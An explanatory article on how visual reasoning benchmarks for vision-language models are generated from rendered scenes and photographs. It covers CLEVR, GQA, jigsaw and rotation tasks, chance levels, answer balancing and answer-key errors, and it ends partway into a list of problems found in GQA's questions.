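# Visual reasoning tests generated automatically from photographs

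## What is an automatically generated visual reasoning test?

An automatically generated visual reasoning test is a set of questions about images, with an answer key, that a program produces without anyone writing each question. Researchers use such tests to measure vision-language models, which are AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text. For example, a model given a photo of a kitchen and the question "How many chairs are there?" might answer "four". GPT, Gemini, Claude and Qwen are families of vision-language models. *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys their uses, from reading documents to steering robots, and their typical failures, such as mentioning objects that the image does not contain. "Visual reasoning" is a loose label for questions that require more than recognizing an object, such as counting, comparing, following a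 spatial relation or working out how parts fit together.

Some programs draw their own pictures. Others start from a photograph and cut, mask or rotate it, or read labels that someone attached to it earlier. Photographs include the clutter of the real world, but they make automatic generation harder because the program lacks the complete information it has about a picture it drew.

### Items, answers and guessing

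A test consists of items, each made up of one or more images, a question, any answer options and a recorded answer, which is the one the test counts as correct. For example, an item might have a street photo, the question "Is there a bus in the image?" and the recorded answer "yes". Programs usually write questions by filling in a template, a fixed wording with slots. The template "Is there a ___ in the image?" can produce questions about a bus, a dog or an umbrella. The wrong options in a multiple-choice item are called distractors. If the task is to find the piece missing from a photo, the distractors might be three pieces from elsewhere.

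The usual score is exact-match accuracy, the share of items on which the model's answer is identical to the recorded one, so 770 matches in 1,000 items make 77%. This score is very easy to compute, but a model that answers "sofa" when the recorded answer is "couch" gets no credit. Li and colleagues note that exact match often rejects answers that a person would accept, which is one reason most benchmarks stick to multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

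An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing. The chance level is 50% for yes-or-no items and 25% for items with four options. *PolyComp* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning about shapes built from joined cubes, has a chance level of 25%, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 50.0%. If a model guesses evenly among the options whenever it can't solve an item, a score of 50% means that it could solve only a third of the items. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 27.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.8% to 32.5%, which is consistent with pure guessing.

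How far above chance a score must be to be statistically significant depends on the number of items. In *Jigsaw-Puzzles*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate this threshold for their benchmark of 1,100 photographs. Where guessing yields 25%, a model must score 27.30% to beat chance at the usual 5% significance level.

### Where the items come from

People can write the questions by hand. The best-known early collection of this type is VQA v1.0, which Zakari, Owusu and colleagues (2022) describe in *VQA and Visual Reasoning*. It has 614,163 questions about images, each with answers from ten annotators. People ask about whatever they notice, so their questions are more varied than those a program can produce from a few dozen templates. But their questions also follow patterns, and Zakari and colleagues report that a model can answer a number of the VQA questions without the image. Writing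 questions by hand is also slow. *NoteVQA* (AllSpark Team, 2026), a recent set of real human questions, draws on what users of the Chinese image-sharing platform Xiaohongshu ask each other about their photographs, and has 252 items.

Instead of using a photograph, a program can generate the image and the question together. The image is then a synthetic scene, which software renders from a 3D description or draws for the test. Nikolenko (2019) argues in *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning* that this makes economic sense because 3D modeling, though still mostly manual, is a one-time investment that can then produce a potentially unlimited number of perfectly labeled images.

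The remaining option is for a program to derive questions from existing photographs. For COCO-QA, an early collection, a language-processing algorithm turned people's captions of photographs into questions. Zakari and colleagues complain that many of the questions were badly phrased or misspelled, and some were incomprehensible. The algorithm sometimes misinterpreted the captions it worked from.

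### CLEVR, the clean case

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) shows how a test can be generated when no information is missing, because it uses rendered scenes and the program has complete information about every picture. The name stands for Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning. It also honors Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. Johnson and colleagues suspected that models were relying on cues in a similar way. For example, "snow" is a good guess for "What covers the ground?" even without looking at the photo, because people tend to ask that question when there is snow.

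The CLEVR world contains only 96 kinds of object. Each is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colors. Objects can be to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind one another. The program first creates a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. It places three to ten objects in the scene, choosing the number and each object's shape, size, material, color and position at random. Blender, a free 3D graphics program, then turns the scene graph into an image, with the camera and lights shifted slightly each time. Because the scene graph is made before the image, nobody has to look at the image to identify what it contains.

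"Behind" is a slippery word, and Johnson and colleagues gave up on matching everyday usage. They take the direction in which the camera looks and project it onto the ground, which gives a vector $b$. Object A, at ground position $p_A$, is behind object B exactly when

$$p_A \cdot b > p_B \cdot b$$

The rule gives an answer even when A is so slightly farther back than B that no viewer could tell. The question would then be unfair, even though the recorded answer was correct. The program therefore spaces objects apart. According to the generator's documentation, *CLEVR Image Generation*, each new object must keep a minimum distance from the centers of all the others, and every pair must also differ by at least a set amount both from left to right and from front to back. If the program cannot find a position that meets these requirements after a fixed number of tries, it deletes all the objects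 and starts over.

The program also checks that every object is visible. It makes a version of the image with no shading, in which each object has its own flat color, and requires at least 100 pixels of each color. Without this check, a counting question would include an object completely hidden behind another, because that object would still be in the scene graph.

### From scene graph to answer

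The questions come from 90 question families. Each family has one template for a functional program and, on average, four text templates that word the same question differently. A functional program is a chain of small operations, such as filtering objects by color or counting them, that a computer can run on the scene graph to produce the answer. The model reads the text. The researchers wrote one or two wordings per family and paid crowdworkers to rephrase them.

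Take an imaginary scene with five objects, listed from front to back:

| Object | Size | Color | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small | gray | rubber | cube |
| 2 | large | blue | metal | cylinder |
| 3 | small | red | rubber | sphere |
| 4 | large | red | metal | cube |
| 5 | large | green | metal | sphere |

One family has the wording "How many C M things are there?", where C is a slot for a color and M a slot for a material. Its program template is `count(filter_color(C, filter_material(M, scene())))`. To ask about red things of any material, the generator sets C to "red" and leaves M empty, which removes the material filter. This produces the question "How many red things are there?" and the program `count(filter_color(red, scene()))`. The computer runs the program from the inside out. `scene()` returns all five objects, `filter_color` keeps objects 3 and 4, and `count`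 returns 2, which is recorded as the answer.

"What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" takes more steps:

`query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, relate(behind, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, scene()))))))`

The inner filter finds the cylinder, object 2. `relate` returns everything behind it, objects 3, 4 and 5. The outer filter keeps the only cube among them, object 4, and `query_color` returns "red".

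The `unique` function, which appears twice in that chain, accepts a set with exactly one object and raises an error for anything else. If the gray cube were moved to the back of the scene, there would be two cubes behind the cylinder. "The cube" would no longer identify a single object, so `unique` would fail and the generator would discard the question. Johnson and colleagues call such a question ill-posed.

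The opposite fault is a question with unnecessary detail. If the gray cube is removed, only one cube is left, so a model could ignore the words "behind the cylinder" and still be right. Johnson and colleagues call such questions degenerate, and the generator rejects them too. Unlike an ill-posed question, which makes the answer key wrong or arbitrary, a degenerate question has a correct key but is easier than it looks.

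The generator fills a template's slots one at a time, checking the scene graph as it goes. If a scene contains no sphere, it drops every question about "the sphere" without trying the remaining slots. Picking all the values at random and discarding the failures would take too long, because a template can have up to 19 slots and most combinations fail.

The definition of degeneracy misses some questions that a model can answer without following every step. If the gray cube at the front were red, the question about the color of the cube behind the cylinder would pass both checks, because there are two cubes and the cylinder is needed to tell them apart. But both cubes would be red, so a model that never looked for the cylinder would answer correctly. To measure how much this matters, Johnson and colleagues computed, for each question, the shortest program that still gives the same answer on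 that scene. On questions about attributes such as color, the accuracy of the models they tested fell as that shortest program grew longer, and it seemed unrelated to the length of the original question.

### Evening out the answers

Even if every question is well posed, a model can do well without using the images when some answers are more common than others. For example, if most "How many..." questions have the answer "one", a model can learn to give that answer every time. CLEVR addresses this with rejection sampling. Its generator produces more candidate questions than it needs and discards those whose answers are already too common in their question family, until the answers are roughly equally frequent.

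Johnson and colleagues tested how well this worked by training a network on the questions without the images. On questions about size, color, material and shape, the network did about as well as guessing among the two sizes (50%), eight colors (12.5%), two materials (50%) and three shapes (33.3%). It beat chance on other questions. It reached 60% on questions about whether something exists, where chance was 50%, probably because a longer description ("large red cube" rather than "red cube") fits fewer objects and makes "no" more likely. It reached 42% on counting questions, although the possible answers run from zero to ten. High counts are rare because scenes hold at most ten objects and the questions concern only some of them, and the generator could push the answers toward an even spread but could not guarantee one.

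The finished set has 100,000 images and 999,968 questions, of which 853,554 are unique.

### A perfect score on a small world

Johnson and colleagues warned that accuracy on CLEVR is not an end goal, because a hand-crafted system with built-in knowledge of the CLEVR world might do well on the test but fail outside that world. They wanted researchers to use CLEVR alongside other tests.

*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 model that works roughly that way. It translates the image into a scene description and the question into a program, then runs the program. It scored 99.8%, which Bahdanau and colleagues attribute to heavy reliance on prior knowledge of the task. More general models had reached 97% to 99% by then. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote new questions by combining familiar CLEVR phrases in ways the original generator never did, and models with near-perfect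 CLEVR scores often struggled with them.

In *Measuring CLEVRness*, Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022) kept the questions the same and trained a second network to move the objects in a scene so that a model would change its answer. They re-ran the functional program on the altered scene graph to check that the correct answer had not changed. A model with 99.7% accuracy on CLEVR averaged 93.7% when the second network could tailor its moves to batches of ten questions, and in the worst batch its accuracy fell from 100% to 60%. With batches of a thousand, the average was 98.5%. This looks like a real weakness, though finding it takes an adversarial search.

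CLEVR is no longer hard for general-purpose models either. In *Can Argus Judge Them All?* (2025), a small one, Qwen-2.5VL-3B-Instruct, scored 97.4% zero-shot, meaning without prior training on the task. Researchers still use CLEVR's generator to make new data. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes an extended version that produced about a million scenes for training, and *CVT-Bench* (2026) uses the original pipeline for 100 scenes and 5,703 questions about how a scene would look from another viewpoint. Both used the generator to get an answer key directly from the coordinates.

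### What a photograph lacks

*CVT-Bench* also includes 100 real indoor scenes. Coordinates were not enough for these, so two annotators checked the objects' identities and the relations between them by hand. A photograph is a grid of colored pixels, with no record of where the chairs are, how many there are or which one stands behind the table, so there is no scene graph for `filter_color` to filter.

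A vision-language model could look at the photo and write the answer key. Li and colleagues describe similar pipelines, in which a language model writes questions and answers from captions. They add that the output can be unfaithful to the source, so filters and crowdworkers have to clean it up. Using such a key to test vision-language models is also a problem, because a better model loses points when it correctly answers a question that the model that wrote the key got wrong.

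Two remedies avoid relying on a model's judgment. The first is an answer by construction, which the program has because it made the change the question asks about. In the Jigsaw-Puzzles benchmark, a program cuts a photograph into four pieces and shuffles them, and the question asks for the original order. Because the program did the shuffling, it has the answer without having to identify what the photograph shows. The second is an inherited label, an answer taken from annotations that people or software had already attached to the photograph. *GQA* (2019) cleans up existing scene graphs for a large collection of photographs and pairs each question with a functional program, much as CLEVR does. With labels, a program can ask what stands to the left of the refrigerator, which it could not do by cutting and shuffling alone. But if the annotator mistook a freezer for a refrigerator, the answer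 key repeats the mistake.

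## How does altering a photograph produce a question with a known answer?

To make a question out of a photograph, a program can pick a change at random, apply it and save what it picked. The question asks the model to work out the change from the altered image, and the saved choice becomes the recorded answer. In symbols, let $I$ be the photograph, $\theta$ the random choice and $T_\theta$ the operation that carries it out. Then

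$$\text{image shown} = T_\theta(I), \qquad \text{recorded answer} = g(\theta)$$

where $g$ only puts the choice into the format of the question. If $\theta$ is "rotate by 180 degrees" and option D reads "180", then $g(\theta)$ is "D". The photograph $I$ does not appear in the formula for the answer. The program would record the same answer for a photo of a harbor and a photo of a wedding cake.

Altering images to make questions with known answers is a method older than vision-language models. *JigShape* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 2016, when Noroozi and Favaro trained an image network on jigsaw puzzles to make it better at later tasks such as detecting objects. The puzzles were useful for training because nobody had to label them. Several groups now train vision-language models on puzzles for the same reason, and others have started to use puzzles as tests.

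### Pieces and gaps

The Jigsaw-Puzzles benchmark, published by Lyu and colleagues at the language-processing conference EMNLP 2025, applies five kinds of change to the same 1,100 photographs. Two experts chose the photographs by hand, and a program then makes the items from a fixed template for each task. Two of the five tasks have an easy and a hard version, so there are seven settings. The published accuracies are consistent with one item per photograph in each setting, which would make 7,700 items. The templates generally end with an instruction to reply with only the answer, so that a program can also mark the replies.

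In Missing Piece Selection, the program cuts a region out of the photograph and leaves a white gap. It mixes the missing piece with three distractors and records the letter of the real piece as the answer. The model gets the photograph with the gap and then the four candidates, as five separate images, and has to reply A, B, C or D.

The easy version uses random distractors, so color alone may be enough to identify the right piece, as when the gap is in a blue sky and only one candidate is blue. The hard version picks distractors with CLIP, a 2021 model that converts each image into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for images with similar content. The program keeps distractors whose numbers are close to those of the real piece. The wording of the question stays the same. The change made a large difference to some models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, fell from 87.18% to 63.27%.

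CLIP's similarity scores are sometimes wrong, but these errors mostly affect how hard an item is. The recorded answer is still the letter of the piece the program cut out. The item becomes ambiguous only if a distractor is so similar to that piece that it fits the gap equally well.

*VisRes Bench* (2025) includes a closely related task. Its program covers an 80-by-80-pixel patch of the photograph with a white tile outlined in black, then combines the photograph and four candidate patches into a single 512-by-512-pixel image. This version works with models that accept only one image at a time, whereas Jigsaw-Puzzles requires models that accept several.

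In Piece Localization, the model has to match one piece of a photograph to the gap it came from. In the easy version, the program divides the photograph into a 2×2 grid, masks two of the quarters and labels them A and B. It then shows the model the piece that was behind one of the masks. In the hard version, it uses a 3×3 grid and masks four squares, labeled A to D. The program records the letter of the gap the piece came from as the answer.

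The hard version leaves slightly more of the photograph visible than the easy one, five ninths instead of half. It should still be harder, because each piece shows only a ninth of the photograph and could belong in any of four places. But having four places also lowers the chance level from 50% to 25%, which makes the raw accuracies misleading. GPT-4o scored 61.55% on the easy version and 53.45% on the hard one. If it guessed evenly among the possible answers whenever it couldn't solve an item, it solved about 23% of the easy items and 38% of the hard ones. The same calculation for Gemini-2.5-Pro gives 58% and 48%, which is the expected order. "Easy" and "hard" therefore describe how the program builds the items, and the hard items are not harder for some models.

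### Neighbors and altered quarters

For Connection Verification, the program cuts the photograph through the center into four quarters and shows the model two of them, chosen at random. The model has to reply A if they were side by side, B if one was above the other and C if they were not adjacent. The program gets the recorded answer from the positions alone. Two quarters from the same row make it A, two from the same column make it B, and anything else is a diagonal pair, which makes it C. There are six possible pairs:

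| Recorded answer | Pairs of quarters |
|---|---|
| A, side by side | top left and top right; bottom left and bottom right |
| B, one above the other | top left and bottom left; top right and bottom right |
| C, not adjacent | top left and bottom right; top right and bottom left |

Random guessing among three options gives a chance level of 33.33%. Each answer is correct for two of the six pairs in a 2×2 grid, so a model that always replies with the same letter can also expect to score a third. A 3×3 grid lacks this balance. Of its 36 pairs, 6 are side by side, 6 are one above the other and 24 are not adjacent. A model could then score 67% by always replying C, unless the program evened out the answers as CLEVR's generator does.

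In Anomaly Detection, the program either leaves the photograph unchanged or rotates or mirrors one of its quarters in place. The model has to report whether anything has changed and, if so, which quarter and how. There are nine possible answers, because each of the four quarters can be changed in two ways and the photograph can also be unchanged. Guessing evenly among the nine would be right 11% of the time.

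Lyu and colleagues nevertheless give a chance level of 28.13%. The figure fits a guesser that works in stages, provided that half the photographs are unaltered. The guesser first flips a coin for whether anything has changed. If the coin lands on "yes", it picks a quarter and a kind of change at random. On an unaltered photograph this is right half the time. On an altered one it takes three lucky guesses, with a probability of ½ × ¼ × ½, or 1/16. Together that gives

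$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{16} = 0.28125$$

If this reconstruction is right, reporting every photograph as unchanged would score about 50%, much better than guessing. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B may have done something like this. It scored 52.36% on Anomaly Detection, ahead of several models that were far better than it was at Missing Piece Selection, where it scored close to chance.

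### Four quarters, 24 orders

Order Restoration, in which the model puts four shuffled quarters back in order, is the task that most resembles a jigsaw puzzle.

Take an imaginary photo of a village square. It has a church tower at the top left, the crown of a tree at the top right, the church door at the bottom left and a bench at the bottom right. After shuffling, the model receives the quarters in this order:

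| Image | What it shows | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | crown of the tree | top right |
| 2 | bench | bottom right |
| 3 | church tower | top left |
| 4 | church door | bottom left |

Under the template, the answer lists the image numbers from top left to top right, then from bottom left to bottom right. The correct order is therefore [3, 1, 4, 2].

The four images can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. One is correct, and the program draws three distractors at random from the other 23. If the correct order is [3, 1, 4, 2], the model might be given the options A: [2, 4, 1, 3], B: [3, 1, 4, 2], C: [3, 4, 1, 2] and D: [1, 2, 3, 4], and the recorded answer would be "B".

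This task has no equivalent of the CLIP step in Missing Piece Selection, so the difficulty of the distractors depends on chance. Of the 23 wrong orders, six have two images in the right place, eight have one and nine have none. Option C above only swaps the tree and the church door, while option D has every image in the wrong place.

Option A is wrong because it lists where each image goes (image 1 to the second place, image 2 to the fourth, and so on) instead of which image goes in each place. A model could reconstruct the village square correctly and still choose A by misreading this convention. The two readings give the same list for 10 of the 24 orders. For the other 14, the misread list appears among the distractors only 3 times in 23, so a model that made this mistake would usually find its answer missing from the options and could reconsider.

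Order Generation is an extra task on 220 of the photographs. It asks the same question without options, so the model has to write out the order itself. The chance level drops to 1 in 24, or 4.17%, and a list with only two images in the right place scores zero. Without options, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on these photographs fell from 70.91% to 30.00%, while people scored 94.09%. The lower chance level explains only part of the drop. Options also let a model rule out wrong orders without working out the right one.

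### One number for seven settings

The benchmark's overall score is the plain average of the seven settings, and Order Generation does not count toward it. These are the chance levels:

| Setting | Possible answers | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Missing Piece Selection, easy | 4 pieces | 25.00% |
| Missing Piece Selection, hard | 4 pieces | 25.00% |
| Piece Localization, easy | 2 places | 50.00% |
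| Piece Localization, hard | 4 places | 25.00% |
| Connection Verification | 3 relations | 33.33% |
| Anomaly Detection | unchanged, or 8 changes | 28.13% |
| Order Restoration | 4 orders | 25.00% |

Their average is the chance level for the benchmark as a whole:

$$\frac{25 + 25 + 50 + 25 + 33.33 + 28.13 + 25}{7} = 30.21$$

A plain average gives double weight to the two tasks that have an easy and a hard version. One of these is Missing Piece Selection, on which the best models make almost no mistakes, while Order Restoration counts for a seventh of the overall score. Gemini-2.5-Pro's overall score is 77.14%, but it would be 74.30% if all five tasks had equal weight.

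### JigShape's interlocking pieces

Straight cuts can leave interchangeable pieces, such as two rectangles of plain sky. Li, Yang and colleagues therefore wrote a generator that cuts photographs into interlocking jigsaw pieces.

The generator takes a photograph and a grid size $N$ of 4, 8, 12 or 16. It resizes the photograph so that the height and width are divisible by $N$, then divides it into $N^2$ equal cells, one for each puzzle piece. The puzzle's outer edges are flat. Where two pieces share an edge, the generator randomly chooses which one gets a tab (a semicircular bump) and gives the other a blank (the matching hollow). There are $2N(N-1)$ shared edges, so a 4×4 puzzle needs 24 random choices and a 16×16 puzzle needs 480.

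For each piece, the generator then makes a mask, a kind of stencil that marks which pixels belong to the piece. If a cell is $h$ pixels high and $w$ pixels wide, each tab has the radius

$$r = \text{tab ratio} \times \frac{\min(h, w)}{2}$$

and sits at the midpoint of its edge. The tab ratio for a 4×4 puzzle is 0.15, so a cell of 200 by 200 pixels gets tabs with a radius of 15 pixels. The ratio rises to 0.28 for a 16×16 puzzle, where the pieces are small and the tabs would otherwise be hard to see. A tab sticks out into the neighboring cell and takes its pixels from there, so it carries a sliver of the neighbor's part of the picture.

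Finally, the generator numbers the pieces at random, starting from 0, and lays them out unrotated in numerical order, with the numbers visible. The model has to give the row and column of every piece. The prompt includes a warning that piece 0 may not belong in the first position. A reply that the marking program cannot read counts as entirely wrong.

The dataset card for *JigShape* shows part of a recorded answer for a 4×4 puzzle. Piece 7 belongs in the top-left corner (row 0, column 0), and piece 9 belongs immediately to its right. The file also lists the pieces' edges. Piece 7 is flat on the top and left and has a tab on the right, and piece 9 has a blank on the left to receive that tab.

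All the random choices depend on a starting number called the seed, so anyone who runs the generator on the same photograph with the same seed gets the same tabs and numbering. For comparison, Li, Yang and colleagues remade 500 of the 4×4 puzzles with the same seeds but straight cuts, so that the two versions differ only in the shape of the edges. They also confirmed that the generator's pieces fit back together into exactly the original image.

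Unlike Order Restoration, JigShape gives credit for each correctly placed piece. Li, Yang and colleagues put the chance level at $1/N^2$, which is 6.25% for a 4×4 puzzle and 0.39% for a 16×16 one. This assumes that the model ignores the shapes of the pieces. A model that used only the flat edges would score much higher on average. Since the pieces are upright, one that is flat at the top and on the left must be the top-left corner, and the other three corners can be identified the same way. A piece that is flat only at the top must belong somewhere along the top, and the same goes for the other three sides. Shuffling any group of pieces at random among their own places puts one of them right on average, whatever the size of the group. That adds one correct piece for each side and one for the interior, which makes nine with the four corners. In a 4×4 puzzle, that is 56% of the pieces, without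 matching tabs or looking at the picture. GPT-5.5, the best of the models that had no special training on these puzzles, scored 69.65%.

### Rotating the whole photograph

*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler alteration. A program crops each photograph to a square and makes four copies, turned counterclockwise by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Without the crop, a quarter turn would make a wide photograph tall, and a model could rely on the shape instead of the contents. The main set has 300 photographs, giving 1,200 items, and a smaller set has 50, giving 200. People had already removed photographs that look much the same in any orientation, such as a tabletop seen from directly above.

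The template defines 90 degrees as a quarter turn counterclockwise and 270 degrees as a quarter turn clockwise, then lists the four angles as options. The program shuffles the letters for every prompt so that a model that tends to answer "A" does not favor one angle.

Every photograph appears in all four orientations, so each answer is correct for exactly a quarter of the items. A model that always answers "upright" scores 25%, the same as random guessing. Niu and colleagues distinguish the two by reporting accuracy separately for each orientation. Molmo-7B-O, for example, got every upright photograph right and every rotated one wrong.

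Niu and colleagues also tried giving the models extra help, such as a caption or a depth map, which is an image showing the estimated distance to each part of the scene. They produced the captions and depth maps from each rotated copy, because ones made from the upright copy could have revealed the answer. For example, a caption written from the upright copy might describe a man standing on a beach, while the rotated copy shows him lying on his side.

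The number of possible answers is easy to increase. In a variant of the test, the program rotates each photograph by a random whole number of degrees from 0 to 359, and the model has to name the number. Exact-match accuracy would be too harsh for this, so Niu and colleagues measure how far the answer $\hat{\theta}$ is from the true angle $\theta$, going around the circle by the shorter way:

$$\text{error} = \min\left(|\hat{\theta} - \theta|,\; 360 - |\hat{\theta} - \theta|\right)$$

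An answer of 350 degrees when the truth is 10 is off by 20 degrees, not 340, because the error is measured the shorter way around the circle. Random answers would be off by 90 degrees on average. Qwen-2.5-VL-7B did hardly better, with an average error of 88.72 degrees, and GPT-4o averaged 61.09.

The recorded answer to a rotation question is correct only if the original photograph was upright. If someone uploaded it sideways, the program will record "0 degrees" for an unrotated copy that is visibly sideways. The jigsaw tasks don't have this problem, because the quarters of a sideways photograph still have an original order.

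### What a program can ask about its own changes

By cutting, masking or rotating a photograph, a program can generate questions about where a piece belongs, which pieces were neighbors, whether something is the right way up and what would fill a gap. The alteration determines the answer to each question, but it doesn't identify the objects in the photograph. Cutting up the village square determines which quarter goes at the top left, but not whether the building is a church, how many people are sitting on the bench or why they look pleased.

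Recognizing the church may well help a model see that the tower belongs above the door, but a model that instead matched the colors along the cuts would get the same credit.

A more ambitious alteration would not get around the limit. A program could paste a picture of a dog into the village square and ask whether there is a dog, but someone would have to label the picture of the dog beforehand. For photographs without a pasted dog, the program would record "no" as the answer, but it could not rule out that a real dog was already there.

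*VisRes Bench* reaches this limit after its first level. Masked patches are enough for that level, but the higher ones need labels for properties such as color and the number of objects. Its makers produced these labels using the photographs' metadata, checks by a vision-language model called Molmo, and some annotation by hand. When they labeled 100 random images themselves, their labels matched those from keywords and Molmo almost perfectly. Orientation was harder to label because the metadata were usually unreliable and the models also did poorly.

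## How are existing labels on photographs turned into questions, and how often are the answers wrong?

A program can generate questions about a photograph if people have already labeled what it shows. Labeling is expensive, so test makers often reuse labels from established image collections, as Neuhaus and Hein (2025) note in *RePOPE*. In one such collection, Visual Genome, crowdworkers drew boxes around the objects in about 108,000 photographs, named them, and recorded their properties and relationships. These labels form scene graphs like the ones used to render CLEVR's images, except that people wrote them after looking at the pictures.

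Drew Hudson and Christopher Manning of Stanford University used these scene graphs to build *GQA*, a set of 22 million questions.

### Cleaning up the labels

The crowdworkers wrote in their own words, so the same thing often has several names. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Devil is in the Labels* that annotators choose more or less at random between "man has shirt" and "man with shirt".

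Hudson and Manning fixed typos, merged synonyms and dropped rare or vague terms. This left 1,740 kinds of object, 620 attributes and 330 relations, or 2,690 classes in all. They sorted the classes into a hierarchy, so the program can look up that an apple is a fruit and generate the question "What kind of fruit is on the table?" They also deleted odd relations, such as a hand "hugging" a bear, and added facts that follow from the existing labels, such as which objects are to the left of others or share a color.

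Missing labels are harder to fix. No annotator lists everything in a photo, so a photo without a fence label may still contain a fence. Where a question depended on an object being absent, or being the only one of its kind, Hudson and Manning ran object detectors, which are models that find and name objects in images. They set the detectors to report even doubtful sightings, and the program treated an object as absent only if the detectors didn't report it. *DeiSAM* (2024), which used Visual Genome to test whether models can find a described object, concluded that the dataset's errors and gaps can't be cleaned up automatically without an outside check of this kind. *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* (2017) took a more cautious approach and used Visual Genome only for questions about color and position.

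### From scene graph to question

GQA has 524 question patterns in 117 groups. Hudson and Manning wrote 250 of the patterns by hand and made the other 274 by replacing words in human questions with slots. One pattern is "What \<type\> is \<theObject\>, \<attribute\> or \<cAttribute\>?", which can become "What color is the apple on the table, red or green?"

The program fills the object slot with a phrase that identifies a single object. If the detectors confirm that there is only one bear, it uses "the bear". Otherwise it adds details from the graph, as in "the white bear" or "the animal behind the tree". These phrases can be nested, so a short pattern can produce a question that takes several steps to answer. The program rejects phrases that give away the answer ("What color is the red apple?") and avoids relations that usually have several correct answers, such as what is on a table.

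The last slot takes a wrong attribute, which Hudson and Manning call a decoy. It has to be plausible, because choosing between a red apple and a wooden one would be too easy. The program picks decoys that are likely for that object and fit the rest of the scene. It also skips any attribute too close to the correct one, such as pink for something orange, using lists Hudson and Manning wrote by hand.

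As in CLEVR, a functional program computes each answer. Take an imaginary photo of a café with this scene graph:

| Object | Attributes | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| table 1 | white, round | |
| table 2 | brown, wooden | |
| apple 1 | red | on table 1 |
| apple 2 | green | on table 2 |

The question "What color is the apple on the white table?" has the program

`select: table → filter: white → relate(subject, on): apple → query: color`

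The `select` step returns both tables, and `filter` keeps table 1. `relate` then looks for an apple on table 1 and finds apple 1. `query` reads its color, so the recorded answer is "red".

Some gaps in the graph only prevent the program from asking a question. If the annotator had forgotten to write that table 1 is white, `filter` would return nothing and the program could not ask this one. Other gaps lead to wrong answers. Suppose the annotator overlooked a yellow apple that is also on the white table. The program would still record "red", although "yellow" would be just as correct. If it asked "Is there a yellow apple on the white table?", it would record "no". The detectors are meant to catch such cases, but they can miss things too. *AGQA* (2021), which generates questions about videos in a similar way, traces errors in its answers to the same two causes: the program assumes that something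 unlabeled did not happen, or that a question has one answer when it has several.

### From 22 million questions to 1.7 million

Most apples are red and most tables are wooden, so a model could answer many of the questions without using the photograph. CLEVR's generator could make colors equally common, but Hudson and Manning couldn't change the colors in photographs, so they could only delete questions to reduce this bias.

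The questions are grouped first by type of answer (all color questions), then by both type and subject (the colors of apples). Within each group, the program works from the most common answer to the least common, deleting questions until the common answers no longer outnumber the rest by more than a set ratio. It keeps the answers in the same order of frequency. For example, if the answers about apples are 70 red, 20 green and 10 yellow, it might leave 25 red, 15 green and 10 yellow. A model that always answers "red" would then score 50% instead of 70%.

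This, along with limits on question types and the removal of near-duplicates, cut 22,669,678 questions to a balanced set of 1.7 million. Hudson and Manning deliberately left the balancing incomplete to keep some of the world's real tendencies.

The functional programs also make it possible to check whether a model contradicts itself. If the apple is red, for example, the answers to "Is the apple red?" and "Is the apple green?" both follow. On questions whose answers followed from ones they had already answered correctly, people were right 98.4% of the time and the best model of 2019 was right 81.6% of the time.

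### One generator for photographs and synthetic scenes

*GQA* is a fixed set of questions, whereas *Task Me Anything* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to make a new test on request, for example for a developer who needs a model that recognizes materials. It can produce over 750 million questions of 28 types from photographs, videos and synthetic scenes.

Each type of question has its own generator, a Python program that works from a "task plan". For a counting question, the plan might specify two apples, one at the top right and one at the bottom left. The program places pictures of apples in a 2×2 or 3×3 grid, fills in a template ("How many apples are there in the image?") and records "2" as the answer. It can vary the background and the other objects, so one plan yields many questions. Other generators arrange 3D models on a virtual table and render the scene in Blender.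 The models come from a library of 1,996 objects, and people labeled their colors, materials and shapes by hand.

For photographs, Zhang and colleagues use 113,018 images with scene graphs from Visual Genome and *GQA*. The templates work the same way, but the plan can contain only what annotators wrote about an existing picture.

The labels on photographs cover properties that the 3D library lacks, such as "steep", "crooked" and "glowing", but they may also be less reliable. Zhang and colleagues searched for the five attributes that were hardest for GPT-4o in each kind of image. Its accuracy on these attributes was 45 points below its usual level on photographs, compared with 5 points in sticker grids and 11 on tabletops. But the five for photographs included "power" and "lower", which hardly make sense as properties of an object, so the labels may account for some of the drop.

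No one can run a model on all 750 million items, so the system estimates the results from a sample. It tests the model on some items, trains a small predictor on the scores, and uses the predictor to choose which items to test next. In searches for a model's best or worst results, this method found 71% of the correct entries, compared with 42% for testing random items.

Labels can also be used to write questions about facts that are not visible in the photo. *ReasonVQA* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2025) links labeled objects to Wikidata, a public database of facts. Its program generates questions such as "How tall is this church?" or "What is the capital of the country where this church is located?" It produced 4.2 million questions, and in a study with 20 participants, 96% of 1,000 sampled questions were correct. Most of the errors involved numbers, such as the areas of cities.

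### How good is GQA's answer key?

When *GQA* came out, a model given the questions without the images scored 42.1% according to the paper's abstract and 41.07% according to its results table. The best model scored 54.1%. People scored 89.3% on a sample of 4,000 questions, based on the majority of five answers to each question.

Scores have risen since then, but less than one might expect. *MATA* (Cai, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.9% for its own system, which combines several models. InternVL3.5-8B scored 63.8%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.4% and GPT-4o scored 58.5%. These are small or older models, but they are far more capable than anything available in 2019, and 58.5% is surprisingly low for a model that can describe a photo in detail. Errors in the answer key are probably part of the reason.

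Luo, Sampat and colleagues (2021) checked 600 GQA test questions by hand for *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'*. They found six kinds of problem:

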